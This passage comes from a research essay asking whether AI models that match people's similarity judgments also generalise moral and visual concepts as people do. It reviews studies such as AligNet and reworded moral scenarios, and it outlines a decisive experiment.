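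The researchers tested three networks, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, each in its original version and in one that AligNet had made more human-like. They compared the new model with one that had the same kind of adjustment but ignored the central photograph. Adding context raised accuracy for all six versions. With the more human-like versions, accuracy rose from 59.8 to 68.7 percent for DINOv2 and from 59.5 to 68.5 percent for SigLIP, a relative gain of about 15 percent for each.

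These gains don't establish that people's similarities shift with context. In the original task, people only judged how similar each photograph was to the central one, and didn't pick an odd one out. A model with fixed similarities could use the same information by rejecting whichever photograph was least like the central one. The researchers didn't report a comparison with such a model, so some of the improvement may come from giving the model the central photograph. They acknowledge that their reconstruction assumes the two chosen photographs are more similar to each other than to the rejected ones, which the original task didn't require.

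The results show that one fixed table of similarities among the three photographs leaves out something people used, so a researcher who matched only that table would miss it.

### Rules and exceptions

People may sometimes classify by a rule rather than by resemblance. Erickson and Kruschke tested this in 1998 and 2002 with categories in which most items followed a rule and a few were exceptions. They then showed people new items whose closest known example was an exception. People still applied the rule to these items, according to *Rule-based extrapolation* (Denton, Kruschke and Erickson, 2008).

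An invented case shows why this is hard for a model that relies on remembered examples. A warehouse worker learns that parcels of 2, 3 and 4 kilos go to the right and parcels of 6, 7 and 8 kilos go to the left. One 9-kilo parcel is an exception and goes to the right. The next parcel weighs 10 kilos.

The new parcel is 1 kilo further from every known parcel than the 9-kilo one is. In the generalized context model, this multiplies all the similarities by the same factor, exp(−c), which cancels out of the probability. The model therefore gives the 10-kilo parcel the same probabilities as the 9-kilo one, whatever the value of c. It can't send the known exception to the right and the new parcel to the left, as someone who had learned a rule with one exception would.

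This result depends on having only one dimension and no response bias, and an actual experiment gives the model more ways to fit the data. In Erickson and Kruschke's 1998 experiments, similarity to an exception affected how likely people were to follow the rule. So people seem to use both the rule and similarity, but a network could match all their similarity judgments and lack the rule.

Whether people judge by resemblance or by rule matters for moral exceptions. Someone who thinks lying is wrong except to a kidnapper might consider lying to a hostage negotiator, a new case that resembles the kidnapper case more than any other. They might extend the exception to the negotiator if they go by resemblance, but they wouldn't if they go by the rule.

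### What a richer notion of similarity costs

Defenders of premise 3 can accept most of these findings and still argue that similarity explains much of how people categorize. Similarity and category judgments agreed when Smith and Sloman's study gave the richer description, and people usually know more than one fact about the things they classify. Similarity also seems hard to ignore. Regehr and Brooks found in 1993 that resemblance to known examples affected how quickly or accurately people classified new items, even when a perfectly reliable rule was available.

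In *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, Nosofsky and Johansen argue that a single model based on similarity to examples can account for many results that other researchers had attributed to separate systems for rules and prototypes. Their explanation relies on similarity changing with context, for instance because people attend to different dimensions.

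The model can handle some of the counterexamples this way. If Thibaut and Dupont's students attended to the legs when classifying and to the tops when judging similarity, similarity governed both answers. A similarity measure that accounts for variation could also explain the pizza example. If quarters usually vary by a hundredth of an inch, and pizzas by 3 inches around an average of 12, a 3-inch object differs from the average quarter by 200 times the usual variation among quarters, but from the average pizza by only 3 times the usual variation among pizzas.

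Denton and colleagues still consider rule-like extrapolation a challenge for example-based models. Experiments may not settle the matter because, as Hahn and Chater (1998) point out, both rule-based and similarity-based accounts come in many forms, which makes the evidence hard to interpret.

Even if the defenders are right that some form of similarity explains every classification people make, matching people's similarity ratings does not establish how they classify, because the similarity that governs classification is not the one they reported. Thibaut and Dupont's students rated the mixed shapes as more like the category they had just excluded them from. Matching those ratings would reproduce the students' attention to the tops of the shapes, but the students disregarded the tops when they classified.

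Wynn and colleagues collected one table of overall similarity ratings for their 50 actions and used it to study ten values. If people attend to different features when judging fairness than when judging honesty, a single table can't be exactly right for both. It may still be close enough to help a learner, since many harmful actions are alike in several ways. But the errors would be largest for actions that are similar overall but differ in the one respect that a particular value depends on.

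New situations make this worse if they change what people attend to. Danger to a third party might barely affect how people rate the similarity of everyday actions, but dominate their judgment of whether to tell a violent man where his former partner is hiding. Even a network that matched people's similarity ratings for this case might weight danger differently in its verdict.

Researchers could ask about similarity in a particular respect, such as "How similar are these actions in how honest they are?" The ratings would then be closer to the kind of similarity that matters for the concept. But to answer, a person has to judge how honest each action is, so the ratings already contain much of the classification they are supposed to predict. Tversky noted that similarity both guides classification and changes with it, and the students who had seen two mixed shapes seem to be an example.

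The other option is to estimate people's attention weights from their classifications and then test those weights on new items. Success would be evidence about the concept's boundary. But this method requires human labels for each concept, which the similarity match was supposed to make unnecessary, and the network's weights would have to pass the same test.

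## Experiments on sampled and new items

Systems that match people's similarity judgments might still agree with them on most new cases, even if the match can't guarantee it. Few studies test this directly by comparing systems with people. Some measure similarity but not verdicts on new cases, some measure only verdicts, and several compare networks only with other networks.

### Learning from 25 actions and choosing among 25 others

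The experiment by Wynn and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Their learner got feedback on 25 actions, then chose among 25 others without learning anything more. They ran the learner with the similarity tables of 20 language models, one at a time. In the feedback phase it had 1,000 turns. On each turn, it picked one of ten actions and received a reward close to that action's average human rating.

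For morality, the learner tended to earn more on the new actions when its table was closer to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.631. But the similarity score used in this correlation includes the new actions. Of the 1,225 pairs of actions, 300 are between two learned actions, 625 are between a learned action and a new one, and 300 are between two new ones. Someone who had compared the systems only on the sample would have just the first 300.

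Wynn and colleagues also calculated the match separately for the learned pairs and for pairs that combine a learned action with a new one. The table gives each score's correlation with the learner's average reward on new actions, for five of the ten values.

| Value | Learned pairs (K) | Learned–new pairs (K*) | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | 0.497 | 0.770 | 0.631 |
| Honesty | 0.347 | 0.601 | 0.405 |
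| Fairness | 0.345 | 0.573 | 0.353 |
| Enjoyability | 0.274 | 0.496 | 0.225 |
| Difficulty | −0.475 | −0.063 | −0.241 |

The average over the nine values other than difficulty is 0.42 for the learned pairs and 0.67 for the learned–new pairs. So a match on the learned pairs did predict better choices among new actions, as the inference implies, but a match on the learned–new pairs was a considerably better predictor. Some of the 0.42 may be indirect, because a model that matches people on the learned pairs probably tends to match them on the other pairs too.

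Cross-similarities matter more because the prediction for a new action uses them directly, while K only affects the weight of each learned action. The simplest case Wynn and colleagues solve has two learned actions. Suppose both have a rating of 1 and a self-similarity of 1, their similarity to each other is 0.5, and the new action has a similarity of 0.6 to each. The prediction is 0.6 × 2 / 1.5 = 0.8. If the learner overestimates both cross-similarities by 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.93. If it instead overestimates the similarity between the learned actions by 0.1, the prediction falls only to 0.75.

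Difficulty was the exception, since a closer match to people didn't help the learner with new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that how hard an action is depends on who is doing it, so the averaged ratings may not reflect anything people share.

The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. With 20 models, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.76 to reach p < 0.0001, yet the study reports that p-value for much smaller correlations. The analysis presumably counted repeated runs of the same model as independent observations, which they aren't.

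In a control experiment, the researchers gave the learner people's own similarity table, which makes every cross-similarity correct by definition. On new actions, the learner made about 18 immoral choices in 1,000, compared with about 438 when the table was based on the length of each description. For compassion, however, the learner with the human table chose an action on the uncompassionate side of the scale about 410 times in 1,000. It had made such choices only about 57 times while learning, so better options were usually available.

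Perfect agreement on similarity did not produce reliable agreement about compassion. Perhaps 25 ratings were too few to learn this value, or a single table of overall similarity doesn't suit every value equally well.

Two further experiments support a causal link. When the researchers gradually mixed each model's table with the human one, the learner improved for every model. In simulations, they replaced the scores of some actions with random ones and computed the similarities from the result. Performance fell as the damage increased, and beyond some point the learner did worse than one that ignored similarity, because a poor match spreads feedback to the wrong actions.

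In all of these experiments, the experimenters chose a learner that relies on similarity, which assumes premise 3. When nine language models made the choices themselves, the correlation between their similarity match and their reward was only 0.1. This is a weak test, because the models made almost no immoral choices and there was little variation to explain. Still, the strong results come from a learner designed to use the similarities, not from the models' own decisions.

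### Vision models trained to match people

The strongest experimental evidence on images comes from AligNet, the fine-tuning method in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. The teacher model matched 61.7 percent of the human odd-one-out choices held out from its fitting. The highest achievable agreement was about 66.7 percent, because people disagree with each other.

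The researchers then collected new human judgments at several levels of abstraction. For triplets of images from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority human choice between 36 and 57 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned models between 66 and 69 percent. The match therefore extended well beyond the objects used to fit the teacher. At least for photographs, this is good evidence on whether a model that matches people on some items will also place new ones as people do.

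The researchers tested classification with four models on ten image collections, using one labelled example per class. Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 combinations. On a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Because people supplied the categories for these images, accuracy is close to agreement with people. However, these tests used newly fitted readouts rather than ones the models had already learned.

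The same data also show that a network can agree with people about particular category boundaries without closely matching their whole similarity geometry. On triplets that test category boundaries, one image classifier agreed with people on 93.67 percent before fine-tuning and 93.24 percent afterwards. But none of the original models agreed with people on more than 57.4 percent of the broad triplets, so the classifier separated neighbouring categories much as people do while relating the broad categories to each other quite differently.

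### Is similarity the cause?

Other recent work finds that human-like representations and good generalisation occur together, but does not establish that one causes the other. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, the vision models that best matched human brain activity and generalised best also had representations that varied in fewer directions around each image. Such representations became more common with larger models and more training data, so scale could be causing both the alignment and the accuracy.

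In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture, size and training data the same and varied only the training objective, in 11 steps from pure classification to pure modelling of what images look like. In each of six comparisons with people, the most human-like networks were between the two ends.

One comparison measured which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original, and another measured errors on unusual versions of photographs. A single change to the training objective can thus affect both similarity judgments and behaviour on unfamiliar items. This fits the idea that a similarity match is mostly a sign of shared constraints. The study doesn't test whether the networks with the most human-like similarity judgments also make the most human-like errors.

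A network should not have to agree with people more than they agree with each other, and the paper usefully measures how limited that agreement is. It scores errors by Cohen's κ, the agreement between two observers beyond what their accuracies alone would produce, and for two people κ is only about 0.39. Suppose each of them classifies 80 percent of the distorted images correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of the images. A κ of 0.39 raises this only to about 80 percent.

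### Small changes to moral scenarios

The image experiments contain little that resembles a new moral problem. For moral judgments, the clearest evidence of divergence comes from a test that compared only verdicts. Earlier work had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated 0.95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes just one letter, to alter the meaning.

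They randomly assigned people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and kept the answers of 374 participants. They gave the same scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70b and CENTAUR, a version of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million responses from psychological experiments.

On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.97 and 0.99. On the reworded scenarios, the correlation was 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for CENTAUR and 0.64 for Llama. Rewording moved people's average rating by 2.20 points, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42 and CENTAUR's by 1.25. The table gives average ratings for the original and reworded versions of five scenarios.

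| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trapping stray cats → trapping rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut → running on the course, to win a marathon | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
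| Closing the lift before an elderly neighbour → mosquito gets in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

People gave 16 of the original scenarios average ratings of 2.4 or higher and the other 14 averages of about −2 or lower. A rater who gave one fixed score to all the good actions and another to all the bad ones would correlate 0.99 with these averages. The models' high correlations on the original scenarios therefore show little more than that they could tell clearly good actions from clearly bad ones.

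We can also treat zero as the concept boundary and count how often GPT-4o-mini's rating and people's average rating fall on the same side. They did for all 30 original scenarios. After the rewording, people's average changed sides for eight scenarios and was exactly zero for a ninth. GPT-4o-mini's rating never changed sides, so agreement fell to 21 out of 30. Four of the eight disagreements are not strong, because people's average was less than half a point from zero, but the other four are fairly clear.

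There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Many of the reworded scenarios are strange. One is about blocking a wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens, and another is about helping a neighbour paint his dog. People's average ratings of such scenarios were often near zero, possibly because they didn't know what to make of them. In ordinary text, a sentence about shaving an elder may well be a mistyped version of a well-known sentence about shaming one, so a model trained on such text could reasonably respond to the likelier sentence. However, Schröder and colleagues told both people and models that the odd wordings were not mistakes.

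Still, the strangeness of the items can't explain every rating. There is nothing strange about running a marathon on the course in order to win, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it as slightly worse than cheating.

The models are also old. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024 or earlier, and CENTAUR is built on Llama. Today's frontier models are far more capable, and it would be surprising if they still confused running a marathon with taking a shortcut. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a 2026 model's judgments would differ from people's, but they are still a good example of near-perfect correlation on familiar cases alongside frequent disagreement on new ones.

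Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise by similarity of wording rather than meaning. This seems too strong even for the models they tested, since GPT-4o-mini's rating for trapping rats rose by more than 2 points after a change of a few words. The study also measured only ratings, so we can't tell from it where the disagreement arose. A model might represent the new sentence too close to the old one, which would be an error in the cross-similarities, or it might represent the difference well but give it too little weight in the readout.

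### The same judgment with different motives

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used more recent models and a much more realistic situation, in which a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, an outside authority or the press. People and five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the physician's moral character and possible motives on scales from 1 to 6. As in the previous study, the researchers measured only behaviour.

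Across the four versions of the story, the models' average character ratings correlated with those of one group of people at 0.90 to 0.95, but four averages are very few for a correlation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 even though it missed the moral point of the story, giving almost the same rating to a physician who stayed silent and one who went to the press.

People and the models differed more in their ratings of the physician's motives. When the physician reported the fraud rather than staying silent, people's ratings of the desire to help others barely changed (−0.01 points), while all five models' ratings rose, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People's ratings of hostility rose by 0.66 points, whereas the models' rose less or fell.

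The study doesn't test novel cases, because the motive ratings concern the same four versions as the character ratings, but its results suggest which ones to try. People who saw the physician as more hostile gave lower character ratings, and this relationship was significantly weaker in four of the five models. If these patterns reflect how the judgments come about, people and models should disagree more about a physician who reports a rival out of spite.

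The disagreement might be small, though. For people, each additional point of hostility went with a character rating only about 0.14 points lower, so the full range of the scale would correspond to a difference of about 0.7 points. The relationship is also only a correlation, and many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can by itself weaken a correlation. So Wu and Dreher don't claim to have discovered how people or models reach their judgments.

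### Networks that match each other

Neither study of moral judgments measured similarity. Some studies of networks measure it and then compare the networks on something new. This makes it easier to see how similarity relates to the results of that comparison, although these studies don't involve people.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They trained half of them normally and the other half with an additional training term that pushed individual neurons to specialise in particular digits. Both groups classified about 98.5 percent of ordinary digits correctly.

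The researchers then compared the specialised networks' internal representations with those of the normal networks. RSA was 0.958 among the normal networks and 0.961 between the specialised and normal ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both comparisons. By these scores, the specialised networks were as similar to the normal networks as the normal networks were to each other. This isn't very surprising, since a rotation can turn specialised neurons into unspecialised ones without affecting either score.

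On heavily blurred digits, the normal networks were right 31.8 percent of the time and the specialised ones 28.2 percent. The difference is statistically significant but small, and both groups did badly on a task where guessing would score 10 percent. Average accuracy also doesn't show how often two networks gave the same answer to the same digit. The experiment demonstrates that networks with equal scores on clean images can differ on blurred ones, but it gives no reason to expect a large difference.

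The similarity between models can also change with the items. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examines whether models that represent one set of images similarly also do so for another, and finds that this depends heavily on what the models were trained to do. How closely similarity corresponds to the models' behaviour also varies between image sets, and the correspondence is strongest when all the images come from a single domain. A match measured on everyday cases may therefore not hold in very different situations.

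The most informative comparison for values is by Liu and colleagues. They represented each of 66 values by the average difference in a model's internal activity between responses that support the value and responses that oppose it. For each of eight combinations of base model and training method, they built a table of similarities between the values. The rank correlation between two tables averaged 0.84, so the pattern of similarities was largely the same across models.

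Similarities of this kind predicted how training on one value spreads to others, but the correlation was only 0.45. The researchers measured the spread with 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. They scored it as the share of the gap to 100 percent that training closed, so a model that followed a value in 40 percent of the relevant scenarios before training and 55 percent afterwards would score 0.25.

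The two figures measure different things, so the fall from 0.84 to 0.45 isn't a loss of agreement between models. But together they limit what matching similarities can establish. Suppose two models had identical tables of similarities, and in each model the table correlated 0.45 with how training spreads between values. The two models' patterns of spread could then correlate anywhere from about −0.6 to 1, so the shared similarities alone wouldn't determine even the sign of the correlation. In practice it is probably positive, because the models have similar training data and architectures.

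### Looking for disagreement on purpose

Choosing items on which models disagree, as Avitan and Golan recommend, can save a lot of testing. If two models classify 95 percent of cases the same way, 100 random cases will include only about five that they classify differently.

A controversial stimulus is an item that researchers choose or construct so that two models classify it differently (Golan et al., 2020). They then ask people about it. Because the models disagree, every clear human answer to a yes-or-no question counts against one of them.

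For linear readouts, we can calculate the best such item. The readouts (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) agreed on all four actions with wallets and change. For one readout to score an item as far above zero as the other scores it below, the item's second coordinate must be −4 times its first. The coin on the pavement, at (0.5, −2), meets this condition. Among points at the same distance from the origin, the two readouts disagree most decisively on this one.

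The AligNet researchers ran a test of this kind on similarity judgments. They selected images on which a human-aligned model disagreed with a comparison model that relied more on superficial style, and every participant agreed more with the aligned model. Because people had no part in choosing between the two models beforehand, this result is better evidence for AligNet than a few extra points of accuracy on ordinary images.

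The principal distortions method from Feather and colleagues applies a related idea to small changes in a single item. Suppose two networks represent a photograph identically, but a small change in brightness moves the representation twice as far as an equally large change in sharpness in one network, and half as far in the other. Comparing the networks on whole photographs might never reveal this difference. The method searches for the small changes to which the networks' sensitivities differ most, and people can then judge which change is easier to see.

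A moral version could make small edits to a scenario instead of changing an image. Schröder and colleagues wrote their edits by hand, but researchers could generate thousands and keep the ones that change one model's verdict a lot and another's very little. They would have to remove nonsensical scenarios, because an automatic search for disagreement is likely to find these long before it finds a real moral problem.

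These methods have two limitations. They can't estimate how often systems disagree in general, because the items are deliberately unrepresentative. That estimate still requires a random sample. They also can't find cases that two models get wrong in the same way, because they search only for cases on which the models disagree.

### What a decisive experiment would need

To settle the matter for moral concepts, an experiment would first have to compare models that agree equally well with people's verdicts on the sampled cases but differ in how well they match people's similarity judgments. Otherwise, a better-matched model might do better on new cases just because it is more capable. The most convincing way to get such models is to fine-tune copies of the same model, some on human similarity judgments and others on scrambled versions of those judgments.

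The experiment would need about 85 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between similarity match and agreement on new cases. With only 20 models, as in the study by Wynn and colleagues, the correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 for the same chance of detection.

The new cases should come in three groups. The first would be a random sample of the same kind as the original items. The second would vary something that never varied in the original sample, such as danger to a third party. The third would consist of sensible cases on which the models disagree. The researchers should write all the cases from scratch, so that they don't appear in the models' training data, and finalize them before seeing any results.

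People would have to judge every case as well. If they split evenly over whether a copied mind has consented, there is no human boundary for a model to match. The researchers could measure how well one half of the participants agrees with the other half, and score models against that level of agreement. They should count agreement case by case, since a model can reach a correlation of 0.99 just by separating good actions from bad ones.

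To locate the source of any disagreement, researchers would need to measure each model's similarities among the sampled cases, its similarities between new and sampled cases, and its own verdicts. They should also fit a readout to the model's internal representations. If the fitted readout agrees with people about danger and the model's own verdicts don't, the geometry is adequate and the fault lies in how the model uses it. If the fitted readout fails too, they can check whether the model placed the new cases differently from how people do.

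The most important comparison would be between models trained on real similarities and models trained on scrambled ones, tested on the cases with a new feature. If the models trained on real similarities did better on these cases, that would be direct evidence that matching similarities helps in situations the sample didn't cover. Doing better only on the random sample would mean that matching helps with cases like those the sample already covered.

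These experiments require many human verdicts, but researchers would have to collect them for only a limited number of concepts. If a match predicted agreement for concepts such as honesty, fairness, consent and loyalty, developers would have some reason to rely on it for an untested concept, though they would still be generalising from the tested ones.
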